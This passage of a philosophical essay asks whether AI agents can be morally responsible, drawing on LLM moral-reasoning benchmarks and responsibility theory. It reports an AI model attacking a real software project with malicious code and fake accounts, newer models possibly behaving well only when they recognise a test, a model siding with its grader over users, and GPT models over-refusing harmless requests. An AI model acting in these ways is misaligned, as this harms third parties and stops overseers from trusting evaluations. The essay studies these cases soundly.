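4. So any artificial agent that could be praiseworthy could also choose to act wrongly.

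Podschwadek illustrates this with MU14, an imaginary service robot at a military base. A drunk colleague is blocking a doorway and won't move. MU14 believes that it could clear the doorway by using its taser on him, but that doing so would be morally wrong. On Podschwadek's account, MU14's restraint is praiseworthy because it also believes that it is good to let the moral belief overrule the practical one. If MU14 held back only to avoid punishment, it would behave the same way but deserve no praise.

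Since MU14 can think about its rules, it may come to doubt them. Podschwadek thinks MU14 would probably soon notice that human moral rules are incomplete and sometimes inconsistent. It might try to improve them, or improvise where they give no guidance. But it might also give non-moral considerations more weight, or stop treating moral rules as reasons altogether. Its wrongdoing would then be deliberate, and making MU14 better at working out what the rules require would not prevent it.

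Manufacturers could try to stop the robot from reflecting on its moral beliefs, though Podschwadek suspects that this may be impossible without restricting its reasoning in general. If they succeeded, the robot would be safe but not praiseworthy. It would be a good moral agent only in the sense that it served its purpose well, as a sharp knife does.

Podschwadek's argument about what praise requires is persuasive, but "could choose to act wrongly" can mean either that an agent is able to do so or that there is a real chance it will. A thoughtful nurse is free to question the rule against harming patients, yet the chance that she would then decide to poison someone may be close to zero. Moral philosophers spend their careers finding gaps and contradictions in moral rules, and very few conclude that they may hurt their colleagues. An agent can therefore have the ability that Podschwadek describes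 and still be extremely reliable.

Podschwadek also ties praise to the assumption that the agent could have acted differently, which Frankfurt's example of Jones and Black calls into question. Suppose a hidden device would have stopped MU14 from using the taser, but MU14 held back for its own reasons and the device did nothing. MU14 seems to deserve as much praise as it would have without the device. So manufacturers might be able to add a safeguard without making the robot less praiseworthy, provided the safeguard left the robot's reasoning alone and seldom had to act.

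Podschwadek does establish that makers who want a praiseworthy machine cannot also fix its moral views permanently. Fixed rules protect patients only from an assistant whose moral views change, so they may look safer than they are to a hospital that cares only about safety. If the makers hard-wire the assistant to refuse every request containing the word "again", it will apply the rule perfectly on the new ward and still let through two in five dangerous requests.

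## Tests of machine moral behaviour in unfamiliar cases

Testing whether real language models rely on shortcuts like the word "again" requires cases unlike those the models learned from, which researchers seldom used until recently. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical abilities of language models. The vast majority relied on tidy scenarios that highlight the morally relevant facts. One might begin, "A nurse must decide whether to give a confused patient a dangerous second dose," which leaves the reader little to notice. On a real ward, the same facts would be scattered through a chart, among notes about diet and visitors.

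### Picking out what matters

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how much this tidying helps. They divided moral skill into five parts: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing their importance, saying why each one matters, combining these reasons into an overall judgement, and noticing what further information would help. They compared people with six language models, all since replaced by newer ones.

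The first experiment used 12 published cases. One was the story of Heinz, whose wife will die without a drug he can't afford, because the druggist charges ten times what it costs to make. Psychologists have used this story for decades, so it was very probably in the models' training data. Members of the public also wrote answers, and the researchers kept the best one for each case. Then 590 other people compared answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five skills.

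The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which can also rank players from the results of their matches. If two competitors have scores *βᵢ* and *βⱼ*, the chance that a judge prefers the answer from *i* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(*βⱼ* − *βᵢ*)).

The human answers have a score of 0, so a model with a score of +0.33 should beat them about 58% of the time. On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five skills, and several did better.

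For the second experiment, the researchers chose 12 cases from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded language and included irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people judged the pairs. The models scored much lower on identifying moral features than in the first experiment.

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | no significant difference from humans |
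| o1 | +0.24 | no significant difference from humans |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference from humans | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference from humans | no significant difference from humans |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of beating the human answer fell from about 53% to 41%. Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighing the features. But no model differed significantly from people in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion. The models' main difficulty seemed to be identifying what was important, which a tidy scenario does for them.

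It isn't clear what caused the reversal, because the new cases were unfamiliar, used less loaded language and contained more clutter, all at once. The models may have been relying on remembered discussions of the published cases, or they may have been easily distracted by the clutter. The human answers changed too, so the models' scores could have fallen partly because people wrote better answers to the new cases.

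There are other reasons for caution. The study used only twelve cases. The human answers were the best of several, so a model that lost to them might still have beaten a typical person. The judges may also have been responding to style. They rated the philosophers no higher than the lay writers on any skill, which might mean that philosophers have no advantage here or that the judges couldn't recognise one. If the judges couldn't recognise it, their ratings of the models are less informative too.

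Kilov and colleagues' results support the predictive objection, because anyone who judged these models by the published cases would have expected too much of them. The results support the constitutive objection less strongly. An agent can't respond to a reason it has overlooked, but a model that does somewhat worse than a selected human answer may still be able to recognise moral reasons.

### Stronger models and more distractions

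A year later, several of the same researchers ran a much larger test and reached a more optimistic conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They had a language model write over 4,000 short cases and kept 1,000 of them. The cases covered five kinds of moral concern, including harm, fairness and loyalty, in settings from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case, then did so again after the researchers added irrelevant details, an emotional but unrelated story, or an unrelated chat.

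A program compared each model's two lists by turning them into numbers that represent their meaning. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on both studies, wrote for the Cosmos Institute that the models "see right through the noise".

This method needs no human judges, but it measures stability rather than correctness. A model that overlooked the same danger in both versions of a case would pass. The researchers relied on earlier studies to show that models handle the cases well without distractions. They also favoured cases with the vocabulary most strongly associated with moral concerns, whereas Kilov and colleagues had removed such language. The moral features may therefore have been easier to find than in the earlier study, even among distractions. Lazar reports that one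 very small model did badly on the cases with distractions, so the test can detect some failures. He accepts, however, that it may not be hard enough to distinguish between strong models.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short emotional texts or pictures before moral questions. A text might describe a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, neither of which should affect whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. But in cases with an obviously better option, unpleasant texts made Llama 3.2 3B an average of 30 percentage points less likely to choose it. Another small model, Gemma 3 4B, became 48 points more likely to call other people's everyday behaviour wrong.

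The two results are compatible. Three of the four models that Shaw and colleagues tested with texts were small, and the largest shifts came from small models. Shaw and colleagues also measured verdicts, whereas the later study, which reused 30 of their texts, measured which features a model listed. A stable list doesn't guarantee a stable verdict, just as a person in a bad mood may list all the right considerations and then judge someone too harshly. A hospital that worries about the predictive objection therefore needs to test both.

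### Marking the reasoning

After listing the relevant facts, an agent has to weigh them against each other to reach a verdict. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, tried to grade this step. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas and weighted each criterion by importance. An answer might gain marks for considering a patient's right to the truth or lose marks for recommending something illegal. Another language model then marked the reasoning that 14 models produced before answering 500 of the dilemmas.

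The models satisfied about 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those on integrating different moral considerations. (The paper's summary gives 41.5% for integration, but the figures it reports for individual models average 47.9%.) In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not identify the risk that students who relied on the tutor would stop thinking independently and play worse in their next tournament. Skill in mathematics and programming did not predict how well a model did.

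These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a good human answer would score. The researchers asked experts to write high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas. Two sets of these answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of a possible 1, so a good answer can evidently score far below the maximum.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, point out that the experts were trying to list everything a good analysis might include, while the models only had to write an analysis, and a good analysis leaves things out. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write marking criteria too. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, the criteria from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the experts had included. The same models' ordinary answers had scored 68% to 72%.

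They also found fault with the experts' criteria. The experts had been told not to tie a criterion to one line of argument, but 44% of the criteria broke this rule, according to GPT-5.4. After GPT-5.4 proposed more general wording and another model reviewed it, the average score of 13 models rose from 71 to 89.

Part of this rise is unsurprising, since a more general criterion is usually easier to satisfy. After the rewriting, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89, almost the same as GPT-5.4. It may reason about these dilemmas nearly as well, but the new criteria may also be so easy that a model can meet them by mentioning the right topics without reasoning carefully. Llama 3.2 3B shows even more clearly that a model can identify the relevant considerations without giving steady verdicts. Its criteria covered 81% of the experts' points, yet this is the model whose choices changed so much after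 an unpleasant text.

The reanalysis therefore removes one reason for accepting the predictive objection, that models seemed not to know which considerations were relevant. It does little to answer the constitutive objection. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons. Lazar co-wrote both of the more optimistic studies, so it would be useful for other groups to repeat them.

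### Do a model's preferences fit together?

An agent could answer every case sensibly and still be hard to predict if its answers to different cases were largely unrelated. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested for this using "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a slightly better outcome than the one before. A ladder about pain relief might run from a treatment that barely helps to one that ends the pain completely.

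The researchers compared every statement on 100 ladders with the same 30 other statements. They asked each model 20 times which of the two outcomes it preferred, swapping the order half the time. Suppose that *p₁* is how often a model chooses the lowest statement on a ladder over a fixed alternative, such as a rise in wages, and *p₇* is how often it chooses the highest. If its preferences are coherent, then

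*p₁* ≤ *p₂* ≤ … ≤ *p₇*,

because improving one outcome while leaving the alternative unchanged should never make the model less likely to choose it.

The proportion of comparisons that met this condition averaged about 60% across 16 model versions. It ranged from 10% for GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained to predict text but not further trained as an assistant, to 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 when it was allowed to reason before answering. When shown two statements from the same ladder, the models chose the better one about 97% of the time, but they did not consistently apply that ranking when comparing the outcomes with something else.

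The test is strict, because a single small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. Seven statements have six steps between them, so a model with the same independent chance *q* of going wrong at each step would pass with probability (1 − *q*)⁶. On that simple assumption, a score of 60% corresponds to going wrong at about 8% of steps, and 80% to about 4%. A model may therefore be more predictable from one step to the next than its score suggests.

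The test is lenient in another way, because a model passes even if its choices don't change at all. Unchanging choices are reasonable if the alternative is far better or far worse than everything on the ladder, but they could also come from ignoring the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6's average choices changed little from one end of the ladders to the other, so its top score may be partly due to insensitivity to the improvements.

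Reasoning before answering improved the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4. The smallest rose from 25% to 58%, higher than the largest scored without reasoning. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score from about 80% to 71%. Larger models also weren't always more coherent.

Models were most coherent about the survival of living things and least coherent about personal freedom and religion. Writing for the Cosmos Institute, Lazar suggests this is because developers train a model to behave as one character, the helpful assistant. Its preferences may be fairly coherent on topics close to that training, but on more distant topics it may fall back on the jumble of characters it learned from human writing. If so, a model's good character would be least reliable in situations its training had not prepared it for, which is the risk raised in the predictive objection.

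Lazar's group has not yet tested this idea, and there is little evidence for it so far. Only one of the 100 ladders was about religion, three about personal freedom and four about living things. Ajayi and colleagues also suggest a different explanation, that models reproduce the disagreements in human writing about contested topics. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to vary how much training a model had received on a topic without changing how much people disagree about it.

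Incoherence also matters to the constitutive objection. Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern. A model that chooses an outcome less often after that outcome improves seems to lack this pattern in that case. But people are inconsistent too, and the study didn't compare models with people, so it doesn't show that models fall below a standard that responsible adults meet.

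### Judging patients and allocating a kidney

A model's judgement about a person may also be a poor guide to how the model would treat them. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models questions from an earlier study of kidney transplants. They ran some models both with and without reasoning, for a total of 19 versions. In the questions, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of harming her health, while patient B has smoked, drunk heavily or taken drugs.

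Models and people agreed almost exactly about whether patient B was responsible for the harmful behaviour, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. But 68% of the people would then have given the kidney to patient A, while models with reasoning did so 9% of the time and models without it 25% of the time. Most versions of the models nearly always chose to allocate the kidney at random.

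Hosseini and colleagues argue that this reflects a different judgement about fairness rather than a failure to act on a moral judgement. The models' average agreement that it would be unfair to decide by the patient's behaviour was 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for the people. The models usually wrote that patient B was responsible but still favoured equal treatment. Many doctors and philosophers would agree with them. A nurse who thinks a smoker brought his illness on himself can consistently believe that he should have the same chance of treatment as anyone else.

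The models also rated patient B much less responsible if he had no access to information about the risk, while people's ratings hardly changed. This is some evidence against the claim that models merely copy typical human verdicts. The models may still have learned the principle of informed consent from medical ethics textbooks, so the result is weaker evidence that they respond to the reason behind that principle.

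The kidney study supports a narrow version of the predictive objection. A model that agreed with a doctor about responsibility would usually disagree with her about the kidney, so a model's similarity to humans at one stage of a moral decision is poor evidence of similarity at the next. The result gives little support to the constitutive objection, because disagreeing with most people about fairness doesn't make an agent any less responsible.

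Lazar describes another study in which some models' decisions did seem detached from the relevant reasons. His group tested models on harmless requests for help in getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, and on requests that a model would be right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while xAI's Grok helped with many of both. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. A refusal that doesn't depend on whether the rule deserves obedience is much like one triggered by the word "again". It is unlikely to generalise well, and it isn't a response to the reasons that would justify it.

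### An attack on a real software project

All these studies asked models for answers, and a model can give a good answer without being disposed to act on it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with its safeguards against hacking switched off and with internet access, which let it affect the outside world. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

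The institute published its account in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and said no harm had resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. This suggests that the model did not attack merely because it took the project for part of the exercise. Yet when the institute asked the model separately about attacking, it often said that this would be harmful.

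The replays changed a fact that should have mattered a great deal, but the model's behaviour stayed the same. The model may have discounted what the institute told it, since a model that has seen many artificial tests could treat such a message as part of another one. That would be little comfort to a hospital, because an assistant that treated real patients as fictional might be just as dangerous as one that gave their welfare no weight.

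This is stronger evidence for the predictive objection than any of the questionnaires. Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognise and understand moral reasons from the disposition to act on them, and notes that an agent can have either without the other. Claude Mythos 5 often showed that ability when the institute asked it a question, but its answers were a poor guide to what it did while pursuing a task, so someone who had tested it only by asking about right and wrong would have missed the danger.

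It is less clear what this means for the constitutive objection. A man who condemns theft at dinner and steals at work the next day is more clearly guilty because his speech shows he understood that theft was wrong. The model's answers could make it more blameworthy in the same way, but only if the understanding behind them was also available during the attack. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, responsibility depends on the mechanism that actually produced the act. The process that answers a question about harm might play no part when the model is working through a hacking task, and the replays can't show whether it did.

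Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Training may have made them less willing to harm people, or they may have become better at recognising a test and behaving well in it. A nurse who follows the rules when she notices an inspector may be less careful on other nights. The lower rate of attacks is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence of how the models behave outside tests if they had shown no sign of suspecting one.

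### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning may partly explain such behaviour. The grader that scores a model's answers is usually another program, and its scores are meant to reflect what users or developers want. As long as they do, a model whose goal is to help people will behave like one whose goal is to get high scores, just as an honest shopkeeper and Kant's self-interested merchant both charge fair prices.

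In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model would side with its grader or with its users or developers when it believed they wanted different things. They taught this belief to versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Versions from later in the run sided more with the grader.

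This is a good test because it changes what the model believes about the grader and then checks whether its behaviour changes. A long record of helpful answers could not have revealed the difference. The result supports the predictive objection, since it suggests that a model may behave badly wherever pleasing the grader and helping people require different actions. But it comes from one run of an older model without safety training, so it doesn't show how strong the tendency is in released models.

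The study also matters for moral worth. If the ward assistant refused a dangerous dose because it expected a grader to approve, it would deserve no more credit than the merchant, though it might still be responsible, as he is. An agent that works out what its grader will approve of and acts accordingly responds to reasons of a sort, but Fischer and Ravizza would also ask whether it could recognise moral reasons.

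### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look directly for the causes of a model's behaviour through "mechanistic interpretability", which tries to identify the internal states and computations that produce a model's output. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the field's findings make it increasingly hard to maintain that language models merely imitate patterns in text. They add that the findings support this conclusion only when combined with an account of what understanding is, and they propose one with three levels.

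On one account, a model has conceptual understanding when it connects the different ways one thing can appear. For example, a single internal feature might respond to a particular bridge whether the text names it, describes it or mentions it in another language. A model understands the state of the world when it links such features into facts and tracks how those facts change. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact method that connects them.

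Experiments with small models show what evidence for the higher levels can look like. Researchers trained one model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that its internal states recorded which pieces were where. When they altered this record, the model's next moves changed to fit the altered board. Another small model learned to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. It first memorised the sums in its training data, but later developed a method that also worked for sums outside that data.

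Neither model used a table of stored answers like Ned Block's machine. The Othello model's record of the board matters to the constitutive objection because it plays at least part of the causal role that functionalists about the mind require of a belief. The addition model is more relevant to the predictive objection, because knowing its method gives people a reason beyond its past answers to expect correct answers to new sums. Both models also weaken Keshet's inference from how models learn to what they lack, because they learned by predicting the next item and still developed more than a list of likely continuations.

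But these examples concern a game and arithmetic, and a model could understand both without recognising that someone's pain is a reason to help them. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that language models, unlike people, run many different mechanisms in parallel. A model may have both a sound general method and a collection of shortcuts for the same problem, and both may contribute to its answer, so finding the sound method doesn't show that the model will rely on it next time.

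On the ward, engineers could look for an internal feature that becomes active whenever a dose is dangerous, whatever words the patient uses. They could then suppress it and see whether the assistant started handing over dangerous doses. If it did, that would be better evidence that the danger had been influencing its refusals than any explanation the assistant could write. If the assistant kept refusing requests containing the word "again" even with the feature suppressed, the engineers would know that it had also been using the shortcut. Véliz would still say that the assistant didn't care about the patient, because the experiment wouldn't show that it felt anything.

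## Holding an agent responsible without settling how it works

Engineers might need years to trace what causes an AI assistant to refuse requests, and nobody knows how to check whether it feels anything. A ward manager whose patient has just died from a second dose can't wait for either answer to decide who is responsible. Some philosophers think he doesn't need to, because people have always praised and blamed one another without settling such questions first. These philosophers start from the practice of holding agents responsible and ask whether a machine could be part of it.

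### Strawson's reversal

In "Freedom and Resentment", Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for the feelings people have towards those who treat them well or badly, such as gratitude, resentment and forgiveness. These feelings depend largely on the other person's attitude, not just on the result. If a man treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you would resent him only in the second case.

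Oimann and Tollon write in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that, before Strawson, philosophers commonly assumed that facts about an agent, such as whether it had free will, determined whether people should hold it responsible. On that view, the manager's resentment of a careless nurse is at best a reliable sign of a fact about her that was already there. Oimann and Tollon read Strawson as reversing the order, so that the practice of holding people responsible determines who is responsible. In Gary Watson's account of the idea, regarding someone as responsible just is being prone to reactions such as resentment towards them under certain conditions.

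This seems to make responsibility depend on what most people happen to feel. But toddlers would not become responsible for breaking things if most people began to resent them for it. Oimann and Tollon report that Strawson's followers usually answer that the attitude must also be fitting, meaning that there is the right kind of reason to feel it. Someone can be terrified of a tame rabbit, for example, without the terror being fitting.

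However, a Strawsonian has to say when resentment is appropriate. A natural answer is that it is appropriate toward an agent who could have understood the demand and met it. Strawson exempted people when nobody could reasonably demand better of them. So even if this capacity matters because of human practice rather than some deeper fact, the manager would still have to find out whether the assistant has it.

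In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) argues that holding an agent responsible requires much less. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment stings, which gives him a reason to keep his promises in future, but not the moral reason, which he already knew. Gogoshin concludes that blame trains people to behave well but cannot directly make them act for the right reasons. On this account, a robot that reliably followed society's moral rules would be responsible, and demanding more would exclude many humans too.

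This may be right about what blame achieves, but people can care about an agent's reasons even if blame can't improve those reasons. The friend would stop resenting the man if it turned out that he had stayed to help someone who had collapsed.

### The Extension Argument

Strawson accepted that blame regulates behaviour, but he thought it a mistake to justify blame only by its effects. Some defenders of machine responsibility do justify it that way. Bernáth calls their reasoning the Extension Argument and finds it most fully in the work of Jaap Hage and Daniel Dennett:

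1. Highly developed unconscious machines and adult humans do not differ in any way that matters to responsibility.
2. If so, people should decide whether to hold either of them responsible by looking at the overall effects of doing so.
3. It could turn out that holding unconscious machines responsible has good effects overall.
4. If holding a certain kind of being responsible has good effects overall, beings of that kind are responsible.
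5. So it could turn out that unconscious machines are responsible.

Hage bases the first premise on the success of physical science, which explains physical events by other physical events. He accepts that a nurse's intention probably has a counterpart in her brain, and that this brain state helps to move her hand. But he sees no evidence that the conscious experience itself has any effect. If it has none, he thinks its absence from a machine can hardly matter.

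Dennett argues for judging blame by its effects. Any finite brain will sometimes make bad decisions, but people take fewer unacceptable risks if they know that others will hold them responsible. Hage thinks the prospect of blame could also affect a program's decisions, provided the program had a broad enough aim, such as making profits or contributing to society's wellbeing. To support the fourth premise, Dennett asks why anyone would care about a kind of responsibility that served no social purpose.

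Bernáth objects that the reasons given for these premises conflict. The first rests on scientific grounds for rejecting the widely shared conviction that consciousness matters to responsibility. The second and fourth rest on ethical convictions that are much more disputed. If science discredits such a widely shared conviction, it is unclear why anyone should trust the more disputed ones.

Hage's best reply is that ethical convictions are generally reliable, and that science has discredited only the one about consciousness. Bernáth doubts that it has. Nobody understands how experience could affect physical events, but nobody understands how physical events produce experience either, so Hage's reasoning would equally show that experience doesn't exist. Hage could answer that he knows from his own case that it exists. Bernáth replies that it seems just as obvious from one's own case that pain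 makes one pull back a hand after hitting it with a hammer.

This part of the objection is weaker than it looks, because Hage can consistently believe in experience and doubt that it has effects. People can be much surer that they are in pain than of what the pain causes. For example, someone who touches a hot stove pulls away by reflex, before feeling the pain that seems to explain the movement.

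A worse problem for the first premise is that experience might matter to responsibility even if it has no effects. A patient's pain would be bad for her even if it caused nothing. Consequentialists who measure outcomes by pleasure and suffering have to agree if they accept Hage's view that suffering never has effects. If something without effects can make an outcome bad, Hage needs a further reason to deny that it can help make an agent responsible.

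A defender could drop Hage's appeal to science and use Semler's argument that an agent can understand moral reasons without feeling anything. This would remove the conflict Bernáth describes, so his objection succeeds against Hage's version of the argument but not against every argument of this form.

The fourth premise would still be hard to believe. Bernáth points out that people who ask whether someone was responsible look at what happened during or before the act, not at what would follow from blaming that person. Scolding dogs often improves their behaviour, but few dog owners conclude that dogs are morally responsible. Dennett's question also has an answer, since a nurse whose colleagues wrongly accuse her of causing a death cares very much whether she was responsible, even if blaming her would make everyone else more careful.

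Bernáth also doubts anyone could establish whether holding machines responsible does more good than harm, since philosophers can't agree on this even for humans. A hospital could compare wards where staff blame the assistant with wards where they only report its errors. It might find the reports worked just as well, but it couldn't measure how blaming machines would change morality over several decades.

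Bernáth advises defenders of machine responsibility to follow Strawson instead. They could say that if people spontaneously came to blame machines, the machines would be responsible, because the community's practice decides who is responsible. This argument would not give anyone a reason to start blaming machines. It might not apply to unconscious machines either, if people can't really blame something without regarding it as conscious.

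### Appearance, attitudes and practices

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, had already proposed something similar. He observes that a court reconstructs a crime from how people acted and appeared, without ever inspecting the defendant's free will, and that some reconstructions are better than others. He would treat machines the same way. If a robot appears conscious, rational and free, people should ascribe "virtual" responsibility to it, regardless of its inner workings.

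Virtual responsibility calls only for virtual blame and punishment, so it is enough if the robot looks unhappy when someone scolds it. People could take revenge on a robot without hurting anyone, but Coeckelbergh has little enthusiasm for this because he thinks such displays would probably make society less humane.

In 2009, Coeckelbergh thought that no existing robot appeared to be a moral agent. He concluded that people should blame users and designers when things went wrong, unless they could show that they were not responsible. An assistant that discusses a patient's interests and apologises for its mistakes comes much closer to appearing to be a moral agent. But Coeckelbergh notes that designers can give a machine whatever appearance they want. A company could make its assistant sound remorseful or mechanical, and it would be strange if that choice settled who was to blame for a death.

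In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) relies less on a machine's appearance and more on how people treat it. According to Gogoshin, Tigard draws on the philosopher David Shoemaker, who adds a third kind of responsibility, answerability, to attributability and accountability. Answerability concerns an agent's judgements about reasons. An agent may be responsible in one of these ways but not the others. On the ward, the manager might ask the assistant to justify the dose and, if the answer was poor, change how the assistant works without resenting it.

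Tigard admits that this falls short of the responsibility people ascribe to each other. His follow-up, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), says that artificial agents aren't similar enough in kind to humans to be candidates for the same sorts of responsibility. This modesty makes his proposal more plausible, but even answerability depends partly on inner process, because the assistant's explanation may not describe what led it to hand over the dose.

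Behdadi and Munthe recommend that philosophers ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally presuppose moral agency, instead of asking what makes something a moral agent. The answer would depend on ethical considerations such as the value of the machine's work, the harm it might do, and how its inclusion would affect relations between people. They found that the debate about artificial moral agents gave little practical guidance, and that many of its disagreements were only apparent because writers used "moral agent" in so many different ways.

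A hospital can use this advice because it allows different answers for different practices. The hospital might let the assistant give evidence to an inquiry into the death but not apologise to the family on its behalf. Behdadi and Munthe also mention Sven Nyholm's idea that machines could share responsibility with the people they work with, and they compare very advanced machines to children, whom we treat as more responsible as they grow up.

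They acknowledge what they call the demarcation problem. A rule that keeps machines out of a practice may also keep out some humans who belong in it, and a rule broad enough for all those humans may let in machines that don't belong. If taking part in blame required a capacity for guilt, for example, many psychopaths would be exempt. If it required only an ability to explain and apologise, a program with a few stored apologies might qualify.

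For some practices, their question also raises the older one. A hospital should ask the assistant for an explanation mainly if the explanation would be useful. But people should condemn the assistant only if it deserves condemnation, which depends on its inner process according to most of the theories that critics defend. Behdadi and Munthe allow such considerations to count when people decide which practices to open to machines, so they haven't dismissed the constitutive objection.

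### Being responsible and being held responsible

In *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, a reply to Tigard, Champagne argues that nobody can skip the question of whether an agent really is responsible. Someone is a murderer only if they committed murder, whatever others call them. To show that blame doesn't create responsibility, he imagines that Chinese officials arrest you on holiday, accuse you of spying and demand to know where a secret briefcase is. You truthfully reply that you don't know, which is also what a real spy would say. After state television broadcasts the story, more than a billion people blame you, but you still don't know where the briefcase is. Champagne thinks robots are in the same position, because they lack the mental states that would make them blameworthy, however convincing their replies.

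The example refutes the view that an agent is responsible whenever enough people blame it. Strawson's followers can accept this, because the viewers' resentment rests on a false belief about what you did and so isn't fitting. The example can't show that robots lack the relevant mental states. Champagne assumes they do, and a functionalist about the mind would dispute that.

Champagne also describes a real case from Quebec, where a woman worked as a nurse for 20 years before officials discovered that she was an impostor. They found no evidence that she had a nursing degree. Champagne takes the alarm this caused as a sign that people care whether someone is a real nurse, however well she seems to do the job.

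But people grant nursing licences, so being a real nurse in this sense depends on social practice, which is close to Tigard's view of responsibility. The president of Quebec's nursing order also said the case was alarming because of what the woman might have done to patients. That is a version of the predictive objection. A degree is evidence that someone will cope with cases she hasn't yet faced, and nobody had that evidence for the impostor.

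In his follow-up, Tigard says he never meant people to choose between two extreme views, and that most theorists probably combine them. Combining them is sensible because practices help settle what people may demand of one another and how they should respond to a failure, but whether a particular agent could have met the demand is a fact about that agent.

### Whom people blame

Champagne also predicts that people will keep insisting on the difference between real and artificial responsibility. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested how people judge a machine that does harm. They recruited 614 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks and kept 513 after excluding those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly.

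Each participant read one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether the story ended with a dry season and serious illness or with heavy rain and no harm. About 43 participants read each version. They rated on seven-point scales how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it.

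Blame depended most on whether Jarvis knew, which accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors did not explain, compared with about 4% for the kind of agent. The robot received somewhat less blame than the human in most versions, but participants rated its action about as wrong as the human's. They also ascribed similar degrees of knowledge and desire to all three agents. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might be speaking loosely when they said the robot "knew", so they offered participants more cautious wordings, such as that it "had information". Participants did not prefer these for the robot any more than for the human.

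The importance of knowledge counts against Gogoshin's claim that our practices concern only performance. Jarvis spread the same fertiliser in every version, but people's judgements varied greatly with what they believed about the agent's mind.

The finding that people ascribe a guilty mind to the robot is less secure. Half the versions of the story stated that Jarvis knew about the pollution, so participants who said the robot knew may only have been accepting what they had read. No version stated what Jarvis wanted, and participants generally did not think any of the agents wanted the pollution. Participants were not asked whether the robot was conscious or whether they would resent it.

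Stuart and Kneer also found that the robot tended to receive less blame when people fell ill than when nobody did. They suggest that after real harm, people may look for a human who is responsible. The evidence for this pattern is weak, because the difference only just reached statistical significance when the robot knew about the pollution and fell short when it didn't.

Stuart and Kneer accept that such results can't settle whether machines deserve blame, since people may be mistaken. If responsibility depends on facts about the agent, the results only describe public opinion. They matter more to followers of Strawson, but even they need to know whether the blame is fitting, and one story about a robot that "knows" doesn't settle that. The study makes Champagne's prediction less certain, because participants gave a robot a good deal of blame without first learning anything about its inner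 workings.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a growing class of machine actions for which nobody seems responsible, because nobody has enough control over them. He called this the "responsibility gap". Suppose the assistant hands over a fatal dose because of a rule it learned in training and nobody noticed. The makers couldn't have predicted this, the nurses followed their instructions, and the assistant may not be the kind of thing that can be responsible.

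Sparrow denies that machines can be responsible, because nobody can punish them. He argued against autonomous weapons on the grounds that they leave a gap in responsibility. He thinks such a weapon has too little autonomy to be responsible itself, but enough to excuse the people who built it and sent it into battle.

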